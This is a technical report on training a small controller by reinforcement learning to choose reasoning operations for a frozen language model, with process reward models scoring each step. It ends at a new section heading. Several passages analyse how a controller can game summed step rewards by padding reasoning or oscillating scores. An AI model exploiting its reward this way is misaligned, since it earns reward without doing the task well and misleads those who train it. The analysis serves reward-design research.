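# Choosing a language model's reasoning steps by reinforcement learning with process reward models

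## How a model can choose its next reasoning step

A large language model can work through a problem in text before it answers. Reinforcement learning can train a small separate program, the controller, to choose what kind of step the model writes next. The controller receives a summary of the work so far and picks one kind of step, called a reasoning operation, from a fixed list called the library. Examples are "decompose" the problem and "refine" the last line. The language model, called the reasoner, then writes that step. During training, another model, the process reward model, scores the result, and the controller learns from the scores to make better choices.

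### How a language model writes its reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the question and everything written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the text breaks a problem into parts or goes back to correct a line, that is because tokens of that kind were likely at that point, not because the model chose a strategy in a separate step.

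Prompts were an early way to influence the process. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed a few worked examples before the question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The working shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, and the answer follows. Given such a prompt, a large enough model writes out similar working for a new question, with gains in accuracy appearing at around 100 billion parameters. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace. Extra tokens alone did not explain the gains, because a model prompted to print a row of dots instead of working was about as accurate as one that answered directly.

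Wei and colleagues used the same eight examples for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks, whether the problem was a one-step sum or a long word problem. On the easiest subset, where one step is enough, performance improved very little or declined.

Self-consistency samples several reasoning traces for a question and chooses the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 traces per question. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method can reject a bad trace's answer when another answer is more common, but it can't correct the trace's reasoning because the vote happens after every trace is complete.

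Tree-of-thoughts prompting does intervene partway through the reasoning. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests it on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model proposes several possible first equations and rates each as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and a search procedure keeps the five most promising partial solutions for the next round. GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games this way, compared with 4% with chain-of-thought prompting. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation, and the model could not go back and change it because it wrote each solution from left to right.

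But a person still fixed the shape of the search in advance, with three rounds of equations for the Game of 24 and a single writing plan for a creative-writing task. Every game goes through the same cycle of proposing, rating and pruning. None of these methods can determine partway through a problem that a check is now needed more than another calculation. A learned controller attempts to make that choice.

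### Reasoning as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. A program acts, receives a number that says how well things went, and adjusts so that actions with good consequences become more likely. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, define by five components:

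- the states, which are the situations that can arise;
- the actions available;
- the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- the rewards;
- a discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the process got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and an episode is one run from start to finish. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

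G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it at 90%, and the third at 81%. A good policy has a high average return, which can mean accepting a low reward now for higher ones later. This suits reasoning, where tidying up a half-finished solution may prevent a mistake in the next step even though it doesn't bring the answer closer by itself.

A common way to learn such a policy is to estimate the return that tends to follow each action in each state. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to test actions it has rarely tried. It updates its estimates as it receives rewards.

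### Token, step or operation

The model of states and actions leaves open how big an action is. For language models there are three usual sizes.

The smallest action a model can choose is a single token. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the transition appends the new token, so all the randomness lies in the policy, which is the language model itself. This is the default in the training that Yang and colleagues survey. Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, chooses each token from about 128,000 options. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts the length of a trace at about 500 tokens for easy school problems and more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. If the only reward arrives at the end, it provides very little information about which of those tokens mattered. Zhang calls this difficulty, known as credit assignment, the bottleneck of the field.

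An action can also be a whole free-form step. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) treats each coherent segment, such as a sentence or a paragraph, as one action. This greatly reduces the number of decisions, but the possible actions now include every segment the model could write, which is too many to list. In either kind of free-form reasoning, the model writes its own steps rather than choosing from a fixed list.

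The largest unit a model can choose is an operation from a fixed library, and a controller makes this choice. In *RL of Thoughts* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the library has five operations: reason one step, decompose, debate, refine and terminate. Each stands for a prompt, or a short series of prompts, that makes the reasoner write a step of that kind. Five choices in a row allow 3,125 sequences, fewer than the options Llama 3 has for a single token. The controller can therefore be very small, and the reasoner can stay frozen, meaning that training does not change its parameters.

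Choosing operations instead of tokens changes the problem in two ways. First, the reasoner becomes part of the environment, which makes transitions random, whereas appending a token is deterministic. The same operation in the same state can produce a good paragraph on one run and a muddled one on the next. Second, the controller can only choose operations in its library. A model reasoning in free form might test a small case first or work backwards from the goal. If the library has no entry for such a step, it happens only if the reasoner takes it while carrying out another operation.

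### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

The reward can be based on a solution's final answer or on its individual steps. For example, a model might solve the earlier tennis ball problem by writing: "Two cans of three make 6. 5 + 6 = 12. The answer is 12."

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Here it is 0 because the correct answer is 11. When the correct answer is known, a simple program can check the model's answer. Otherwise, a trained outcome reward model (ORM) can provide the reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines an ORM as a model that scores a complete response.

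A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step. In the same solution, it should give "two cans of three make 6" a high score and "5 + 6 = 12" a low one, which locates the mistake. The outcome reward is the same for both steps.

A model can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which a 2022 model had answered a GSM8K problem correctly, and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence. An outcome reward would have rewarded all 50. Two is a small share, but the sample covered only school problems and a single model.

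*VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcome rewards and PRMs. An outcome reward is reliable and hard to game if the checker is trustworthy, but it is sparse. A PRM gives denser feedback by scoring individual steps, but it is a learned model and can be biased or badly calibrated, so a policy trained against it may learn its mistakes.

### One problem, four operations

Hao and colleagues illustrate how the parts work together with a problem from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics questions. The problem is to find the area, in square units, of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3.

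The first condition gives the points on or above a V with its vertex at the origin. The second gives the points on or below an upside-down V with its vertex at (0, 3). The two Vs cross where |x| = 1.5, so the region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). Both diagonals have length 3, and the area is half their product, 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5.

With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the reasoner in the example (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba) answered 2.25. It found the crossing points correctly, then split the region into two triangles and gave each a base of 1.5 and a height of 1.5. Cutting the region down the middle produces triangles with a base of 3, so the model's answer was half the correct area.

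When a controller chose the steps, the same model went through Reason, Refine and Debate and got 4.5. Before each choice, the reasoner answers seven questions about the current step. Each answer gets a mark of 3 for yes, 2 for unsure, 1 for no, or 0 if the question does not apply. The controller receives only these seven marks, not the text of the solution. The questions are, in order, whether the set-up is correct, whether the step is clear, whether the arithmetic is right, whether complex work remains, whether other methods are open, whether the answer is close, and whether the step has all the information it needs.

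The table shows an episode of this kind. The wording is simplified, and the numbers in the first and last columns are invented.

| Controller receives | Controller picks | Reasoner writes | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 3 3 1 0 | Reason | The graphs cross where \|x\| = 1.5, at (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). | 0.70 |
| 3 2 3 3 3 1 3 | Refine | The crossing points are right. With (0, 0) and (0, 3) they are the corners of a rhombus. | 0.80 |
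| 3 3 3 2 3 2 3 | Debate | Of three plans (rhombus formula, integration, triangles) the formula is best. Area = 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5. | 0.90 |
| 3 3 3 1 1 3 3 | Terminate | The answer is 4.5. | 0.95 |

In the second row, the mark for clarity is only 2 because the text gives two points but not yet the shape they belong to. A trained controller might have learned to pick Refine after this sort of pattern. By the third row, the shape is clear and several methods are possible, and Debate makes the reasoner compare them before it calculates. The comparison steers it away from the triangles, where the chain-of-thought attempt went wrong.

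After the reasoner writes a step, the PRM takes in the problem and the reasoning so far and returns a score, which is the reward for the operation the controller has just picked. Hao and colleagues report one such score, 0.765, for a partial solution to this problem. After training, the controller no longer uses the PRM and picks operations from the seven marks alone.

Real traces are messier than the table. In the one that Hao and colleagues print, the refinement step, which is meant to catch errors, introduces one by placing the centre of the rhombus at the origin instead of at (0, 1.5). The error does not affect the calculated area because the formula does not use the centre.

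Now suppose that in another episode the controller reaches the second row and picks Terminate, the reasoner answers 2.25, and the PRM scores that answer 0.15. With γ = 0.9, the return from the second row onward is 0.15 for stopping, compared with 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.81 × 0.95, or about 2.38, for continuing with Refine. As the controller learns from these returns, its estimate for Refine in that state rises above its estimate for Terminate.

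Some of that gap, however, comes from the number of steps rather than their quality. If the reasoner had stopped at the second row with the correct answer and a score of 0.95, its total would still have been lower than 2.38, because the longer route adds up three positive scores. An outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer favours stopping early instead, since stopping at once with the right answer earns 1 and giving the same answer two steps later earns 0.81. Yang and colleagues describe this preference for short responses in token-by-token training, where the usual choice of γ = 1 avoids it. Hao and colleagues set γ to 0.9 and allow at most five actions, which limits how much a controller can gain by adding unnecessary steps. The kind of reward therefore affects how long the reasoning runs as well as which steps it includes.

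One solved problem doesn't show whether the method is worth its added complexity. The reasoner might have got 4.5 with any sensible routine that made it look again at its work. Judging the method requires evidence on three questions: whether learning to choose the next operation works better than following a fixed order, whether scoring each step works better than checking only the final answer, and how much performance suffers when a problem needs a step that isn't on the fixed list.

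## What theory says about fixed choices and step rewards

Reinforcement learning theory bounds how much performance a controller can lose by choosing from a short library of reasoning steps. It also shows why a controller that adds up step scores tends to take too many steps. Several theorems compare step rewards with outcome rewards, but language models often don't meet the theorems' conditions.

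### An operation as a long action

In a basic MDP, each action takes one time step, but "refine" may take the reasoner 20 tokens or 300. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) extended the framework to actions that vary in length, which they called options. An option has three parts: the states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. An earlier version of the paper gives picking up an object, going to lunch and travelling to a distant city as examples.

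"Refine" fits the definition of an option. It can start from any partial solution, its policy is the frozen reasoner working under the refine prompt, and it stops when the reasoner finishes its reply. The controller chooses again only after that. Sutton and colleagues call an MDP with a set of options a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can last for different lengths of time. The usual methods for estimating the return after each action still work.

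In a semi-Markov process, the discount depends on how long the option ran, so a reward at the end of a 300-token operation shrinks more than one at the end of a 20-token operation. Hao and colleagues instead apply γ = 0.9 once per operation, so a long debate and a one-line step are discounted equally. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to free-form reasoning by treating a stretch of text as one action and placing the boundaries at tokens where the model is most uncertain what to write.

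Choosing an operation is also metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of it around 1990, in which a computation is worth doing if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the time it takes. *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* (Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, 2014) applied the theory to choosing between sorting algorithms, where one algorithm may be quick on a nearly ordered list and another on a long jumbled one. Its method chose better than existing methods.

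In *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) conclude that people gradually learn to make more rational use of fallible rules of thumb. In their model, a person learns to predict how well each strategy will perform and picks the one that best balances performance against the time it takes. A controller trained on scores from a process reward model learns how well each strategy performs, but it doesn't learn to account for time or tokens unless the reward includes a penalty for using them.

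### The cost of a short library

How much can a fixed library lose? Let the value of a state be the chance of reaching a correct final answer from it. Write V\*(s) for the highest value possible from state s if the solver could take any step at all, and Q\*(s, o) for the value of carrying out operation o in s and then taking the best possible steps from there on. Now suppose that in every state the library has at least one operation that comes close:

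Q\*(s, o) ≥ V\*(s) − ε.

A solver who uses the library for the first step only, and then chooses freely, loses at most ε. A solver who uses it for the first two steps loses at most another ε, because the same condition holds in whatever state the first step led to. Over H steps the total loss is at most Hε. If later rewards count for less, the losses do too, and they add up to at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

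With ε = 0.02 and H = 5, the loss is at most 0.10. If the best possible reasoning solves 90% of a set of problems, the best use of the library solves at least 80%. With γ = 0.9, the discounted loss is at most 0.20 for an episode of any length and about 0.08 for one of five steps.

The argument is a special case of the performance difference lemma, a standard result that *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) also relies on. The lemma gives the exact loss as the sum of the gaps in the states the controller visits, averaged over episodes.

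The exact version is more useful than the bound because real gaps are uneven. Suppose a library is perfect for nine problems in ten, and on the tenth it lacks a step whose absence halves the chance of success, from 1 to 0.5. The average loss is 0.05, which would hardly show on a benchmark. But the ε that holds in every state is now 0.5, and the bound for five steps is 2.5, which is useless for a probability. The whole loss falls on the problems that need the missing step. Nor is there a way round this by clever choice among the other operations. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* proves a converse: if the loss is at most η from every state, then every group of states that the controller treats alike must have at least one option within η of the best. (*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with options in general, of which library operations are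 one kind.)

The analysis so far compares the library with ideal reasoning, which free-form reasoners don't achieve either. A library's advantage is that a controller can come close to using it optimally. Estimating one operation's success rate in a given state to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 2,400 runs. Five operations therefore take up to about 12,000 runs, and a sixth adds up to 2,400 more, which is a lot but feasible. A 500-token trace over a vocabulary of 128,000 has more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, so training on tokens has to generalise from a tiny sample. Adding operations lowers ε but requires more trial and error, so the best library size depends on how many runs are available.

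### When two situations look alike

The derivation assumed that the controller's input identifies the current state. A small controller usually gets only a summary of the state, such as the seven marks in RL of Thoughts, and two different states can produce the same summary. Reinforcement learning researchers call this state aliasing.

Suppose that a sound solution and one with a hidden error both get good marks, and that the two operations on offer have these chances of ending in a correct answer:

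| Situation | Terminate | Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Hidden error | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Refining a sound solution is slightly risky because the reasoner may spoil it. A controller that could tell sound solutions from flawed ones would stop at the sound ones and refine the flawed ones, for an average of 0.80 if both are equally common. A controller that sees only the marks has to treat both the same way, and its best choice is to refine every time, for an average of 0.75.

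If 90% of the solutions are sound, stopping gives 0.90 and refining gives 0.87, so the controller stops every time and leaves every hidden error uncorrected. With perfect information, it would have achieved 0.96. Adding operations to the library doesn't help much here, because the controller still lacks the information to choose when to use them. The loss depends on how much the situations that share a summary differ, and *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (2012) derives a bound on the loss in terms of this difference, including for options.

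Aliasing also breaks the Markov property. The 90% in the example depends on what the controller did earlier. If the controller learns to refine sooner, fewer hidden errors survive to this point, and stopping becomes a better choice. So the values the controller is trying to estimate change as it learns. A longer summary, or a record of the operations already tried, would reduce the problem but give the controller more states to learn about.

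### Why adding up scores rewards length

Even with perfect information a controller can learn the wrong thing if its reward is badly designed. In the geometry problem, summed scores favoured a longer route over an equally correct short one. They can also favour worse reasoning. With γ = 0.9, compare three steps that each score 0.8 with five that each score 0.6:

0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.17

0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) = 2.46

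The five worse steps win, and would win with any score above 0.53. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out the same problem in reinforcement learning more broadly, where bonuses repeated at every step can give an agent more reward for putting off finishing. For language models, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can produce overly long chains of reasoning unless something constrains the chain as a whole.

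The incentive to add steps remains even under a cap on their number. A smaller γ can make the shorter trace return more. At γ = 0.5, the three good steps return 1.40 and the five worse ones 1.16. However, a reward at the fifth step is then discounted to 6% of its original value, so the controller gains little from preparatory work. Averaging the scores instead of adding them still rewards padding with easy steps that score well. Another option is to take the lowest score in the trace, which later experiments in this report compare with summing.

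### Paying for changes in the score

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard remedy, potential-based shaping, in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which could be a PRM's score for the solution so far. The outcome reward stays as it is, and a step from s to s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over three steps from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extras add up to

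[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. If every finished state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is the same for every route from a given question. The extra rewards therefore can't change which policy is best.

The two routes from the length calculation can be given a potential of 0.5 for the bare question, 0.8 (three-step route) or 0.6 (five-step route) for every later unfinished state, and zero at the end. The three-step route then earns extra rewards of 0.22, −0.08 and −0.80, which sum to −0.50 after discounting. The five-step route earns 0.04, then −0.06 three times, then −0.60, which also sum to −0.50 after discounting. The totals now differ only through the outcome reward, which is worth 0.81 to the short route and 0.66 to the long one if both answers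 are correct.

According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the potential can be any bounded function, so a poor PRM can slow learning without changing its goal. For the goal to stay the same, the shaping has to use the same discount as the return, and the final potential has to be zero.

The matching discount is easy to overlook. Suppose a system discounts future rewards by 0.9 per step but sets each step's reward to the plain difference in score. If the reasoner raises a solution's score from 0.4 to 0.8 and then lowers it back to 0.4, the first step adds 0.4 to its total reward and the second subtracts 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. It gains 0.04 without improving the solution, and it could repeat the two steps until it reached the step limit.

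The zero potential at the end is a bigger obstacle for a controller whose only reward is the PRM, because strict shaping then gives every route the same total and leaves nothing to learn. The usual solution is to keep the final score instead of setting it to zero. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a step that earns 0.5 by raising the score from 0.4 to 0.9. With γ = 1 and a starting potential of zero, such differences add up to the last score, so the three good steps total 0.8, the five worse ones total 0.6, and the length incentive is gone.

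*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model's score for the partial chain as the potential. It notes that the step rewards then add up to the score of the finished chain, so the intermediate sentences don't need to be scored. Step scores can still affect the timing of credit, because each step receives its credit when the score changes.

The timing of rewards affects training even if the best policy stays the same. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives an example for GRPO, a common training method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. Two tokens have credits of +1 and −1, which sum to zero. Applying that total to both tokens would change nothing, but applying each credit to its own token makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. A telescoping sum therefore doesn't by itself guarantee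 that an update is harmless.

*SHAPE* (2026) changes the goal on purpose, arguing that the original objective ignores how much computation the model uses. It applies a lower discount factor γ to longer segments of text, which creates a penalty of (1 − γ)Φ(s) on each segment. If γ is 0.95 for a long segment, the penalty is 0.005 when the potential is 0.1 and 0.045 when it is 0.9. The model can therefore explore with little penalty while it is lost, but is penalized more for continuing to write once it is nearly sure. This penalty accounts for the use of computation, which metareasoning requires and a plain PRM score leaves out.

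### Rewarding progress

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which concerns proofs in the computer-checked language Lean, proposes the value of the state as the ideal potential. This value rises as the proof goes well, collapses at the first error and stays flat afterwards, so its changes show which steps matter. Nobody knows the true value in practice, and the paper uses the formula as a guide to what a good step reward looks like, without claiming the formula's guarantee.

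An estimate of this kind needs some policy μ to finish the solution. V^μ(s) is the average return when μ takes over in state s, and Q^μ(s, a) is the average return when the solver first takes step a and μ continues from there. Their difference is the advantage:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s).

It measures progress, meaning how much the step improves on what μ would have achieved anyway. When γ = 1, it equals, on average, the original reward plus a potential-based shaping term with V^μ as the potential.

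Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy μ, even a bad one, is a valid step reward. The expected total of the advantages collected by a policy π equals π's true return minus μ's. Since μ's return is constant, the same π maximises both the total advantage and the true return. Q-values have no such guarantee, as a two-step counterexample in the same work shows. The first step gives no reward and leads to state b or state c. The second step gives a reward of 1 or 0 in b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in c. The policy μ goes to b and always takes the worse second step. The table assumes that the new policy takes the better second step.

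| Route | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Using Q-values as step rewards leads to choosing c, which loses 1/3 of a point, because some reward is counted twice. The first step towards c is credited with the 1/2 that μ would go on to earn there, and the second step is then credited with its own 2/3. The length calculation showed the same fault. If a PRM scores a partial solution by its chance of success, that chance is added again at each further step. Advantages avoid the double counting because they subtract what was already expected.

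The choice of μ still affects how useful the signal is. If μ fails from almost every state, V^μ is close to zero in those states, and the advantages of early steps are close to zero too. The guarantee holds, but the reward is nearly as sparse as an outcome reward.

### Whether steps need rewards of their own

If step rewards only move credit around, perhaps a learner could work out the credit from final results. Jia and colleagues study this for data that already exists, where each record lists the states and actions of one episode and its total reward. Their method looks for a step-reward function whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. For n episodes of H steps, the error in predicting a new policy's return is at most of the order of

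H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and C measures coverage as the largest factor by which the new policy visits any state-action pair more often than the policy that generated the data. Learning from step rewards also depends on C, so outcome rewards increase the data needed by at most some extra powers of H.

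This works even though errors in the fitted function could cancel. The function might overrate the first step by 0.3 and underrate the second by 0.3, and every total would still match. But if many routes pass through the same middle state, the error after that state has to cancel the error before it on every route. The future depends only on the state, so the later error can't adjust to the route that led there. The errors can therefore be large only if they are nearly constant across those routes, and then they cancel for the new policy too.

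The proof relies on many routes sharing the same states, which rarely happens in text. Suppose the data came from picking one of five operations at random, five times, and the new policy always follows one particular sequence. C is 5 if the state is only the step number, but 5⁵, or 3,125, if the state records everything so far, because the last state then identifies the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when actions are tokens, covering the states means covering whole trajectories, which can be exponentially harder.

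A small library of operations limits C. With five operations and five steps, C for data from randomly chosen operations can't exceed 3,125, even if the controller reads the full text, because the reasoner's own randomness is the same however the operations are chosen. The limit for 500 free tokens is above 10²⁵⁰⁰. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect a large benefit from step rewards in a short episode with a fixed library than in a long free-form trace. Giving the controller a summary of the state lowers C further, but different states can then share a summary, which breaks the Markov assumption behind the proof. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates.

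A controller that learns by trying operations has to collect its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome rewards are nearly as good as step rewards here too when a related coverage measure is small. Their algorithm then needs about H times as many episodes as a comparable one that uses step rewards. Without that condition, the gap can be exponential. They construct a two-step problem with d unknown parameters in which reaching a given accuracy takes about d² episodes with step rewards, but a number that grows exponentially with d with outcome rewards.

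These theorems are about the number of episodes, while a second line of argument is about what the model learns about its own steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model trained to judge whether a solution succeeds. If success depends closely on whether each step is correct, the model can't judge well unless the reasoning it writes contains information about the steps, so outcome rewards indirectly teach it to check them. This effect weakens as the outcome depends less on the steps.

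*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) takes the opposite side, arguing that step rewards work by ruling out shortcuts that reach the right answer without the right reasoning. Both arguments can hold, depending on how often wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. This was rare in the school problems that Wei and colleagues checked, but it may be far more common in multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess the right answer.

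### Easy steps and hard ones

None of these results shows which steps deserve a high reward. In *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) model reasoning as a process in which only a few steps matter. Each state is a logical assertion, such as an equation. Easy steps, like rearranging an expression, connect assertions within a dense cluster. Hard steps, like applying the relevant theorem, lead from one cluster to another and have a small probability q. The process is metastable, meaning it stays in one cluster for a long time and then suddenly jumps to another.

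With K clusters of about M assertions each, the reasoner is at an exit from its cluster about 1/M of the time and leaves from there with probability q, so it takes about M/q steps to leave each cluster. If a problem requires crossing a number of clusters proportional to K, the expected time is about KM/q, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the hard steps between clusters ten times as likely divides this time by ten, up to a limit on q. Making every rare step more likely doesn't have this effect, because many rare steps stay inside the cluster.

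The PRM in this model is a list of the hard steps. A search finds them by starting several random walks in one cluster, recording where they go, and noting the first move that leaves the explored area. Building the whole list takes about as long as solving one problem unaided. Kim and colleagues also prove that a learner with access only to the neighbourhood of its own trace can't succeed in polynomial time on a related task whose answer depends on which steps were hard.

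This suggests testing whether any operation in the library makes a jump to a new cluster more likely, which PRM scores alone don't measure. "Decompose" might, if it makes the reasoner look for a new subproblem. A controller whose operations all rework the current line of reasoning could earn good scores for correct steps and still be stuck. The theoretical model is far simpler than real reasoning, though. It assumes that the language model has learned the probability of every step almost exactly, that at most one hard step links any two clusters, and that the reasoner can recognise its goal.

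### When the step scores are wrong

Real PRMs make mistakes, which can add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that guides a frozen model while it writes. A perfect verifier can save an exponential amount of work, because the model can reject a bad step immediately instead of writing whole answers and discarding nearly all of them.

A slightly wrong verifier can lose much of this advantage. In one of their examples, the model writes strings of the letters a, b and c. A string is valid if it has no c, and all valid strings should be equally likely. The verifier's only error is to overrate partial strings that end in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the model picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice over five letters. Over 10,000 letters, the average string has 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, almost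 five standard deviations too many, and the output hardly resembles a uniform sample of valid strings. A library with five long operations therefore has an advantage over token-by-token guidance, provided that the verifier isn't much worse at judging long operations than single tokens.

A delay in the verifier's score can be as harmful as a bias. In a second example, the score reflects the previous step and ignores the latest one. It can't help choose the next step, but it shows afterwards whether that step was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in an algorithm that sometimes erases a step, and they prove that for a broad class of verifier errors, the algorithm's accuracy doesn't fall as the text gets longer. A library can't backtrack like this unless one of its operations can undo earlier work.

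Training can also make the errors larger. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that almost every text a model writes is new to the reward model, and that training moves the policy further from the texts the reward model was trained on. Keeping the reasoner frozen limits this drift, since only the order of operations changes, but it doesn't remove the risk. Chen and colleagues show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely in the worst case, because the learner gets stuck where the data it collects can't correct the reward model. Their successful algorithm keeps revising the reward estimates together with the value estimates, which a controller trained on a fixed PRM can't do.

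## How process reward models are built and how accurate they are

A controller trained on a fixed process reward model (PRM) learns from the PRM's wrong scores as well as its correct ones. Developers usually build a PRM by retraining a language model to output a score after each reasoning step. The training labels come from people, from repeated attempts to finish the solution, or from another language model acting as a judge. The best PRMs find the first mistake in a flawed maths solution about 70% of the time, but nearly all tests use ordinary solution steps rather than the output of operations such as "debate".

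### Labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators a GSM8K problem, a reference solution and a model's solution. The annotators marked the first step that contained a major mistake, which meant that the step was false or that the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. Every earlier step counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After cleaning, the data contained 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

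Uesato and colleagues compared this PRM with an outcome reward model (ORM) by using each to choose among 96 solutions per test problem. The final answer was wrong on 14.1% of problems with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% of those chosen with the PRM and 4.4% of those chosen with the ORM had a mistake in the reasoning. That gap is much smaller than the disagreement between raters. The ORM's scores also matched the human step labels more closely than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on. This supports the theoretical argument that outcome rewards can teach a model to check steps, at least on school problems.

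*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) made the same comparison on harder problems with far more labels. Its released dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They stopped at the first negative step. Most of the solutions were chosen because the current PRM scored them highly despite a wrong final answer, so it must have misjudged at least one step. In a smaller experiment, each label on solutions chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

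The resulting PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. On recent science and maths exam questions it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The PRM and ORM had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM to label them. The models trained on step labels did better at every data size. Lightman and colleagues attributed the near-tie in the earlier work to its small number of step labels.

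The large PRM still missed some errors that read naturally. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counted 5 favourable outcomes out of 30 and answered 1/6, and the PRM gave the miscount a high score. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour she moved, so there are 10 favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

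### Labels from repeated attempts

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a language model called the completer. The completer receives the problem and the solution up to a given step, and writes several endings. A program compares each ending's final answer with the known correct answer.

Suppose the completer generates eight endings from a step and five reach the right answer. The step's soft label is the fraction that succeeded, 5/8 = 0.625. Its hard label is 1, because a hard label is 0 only when every ending fails. If only one of the eight had succeeded, the soft label would be 0.125 and the hard label would still be 1.

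Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. On 160 steps from GSM8K, the hard labels matched their own judgement 86% of the time when the completer wrote four endings. Agreement fell with more endings. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one ending succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% with four endings and 57% with eight. More wrong steps therefore get a hard label of correct as the number of endings rises, while the soft label settles near 0.1.

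Hard problems cause the opposite error. If the completer reaches the right answer from a correct step only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight endings fail and the step gets a 0.

### A promising step and a correct step

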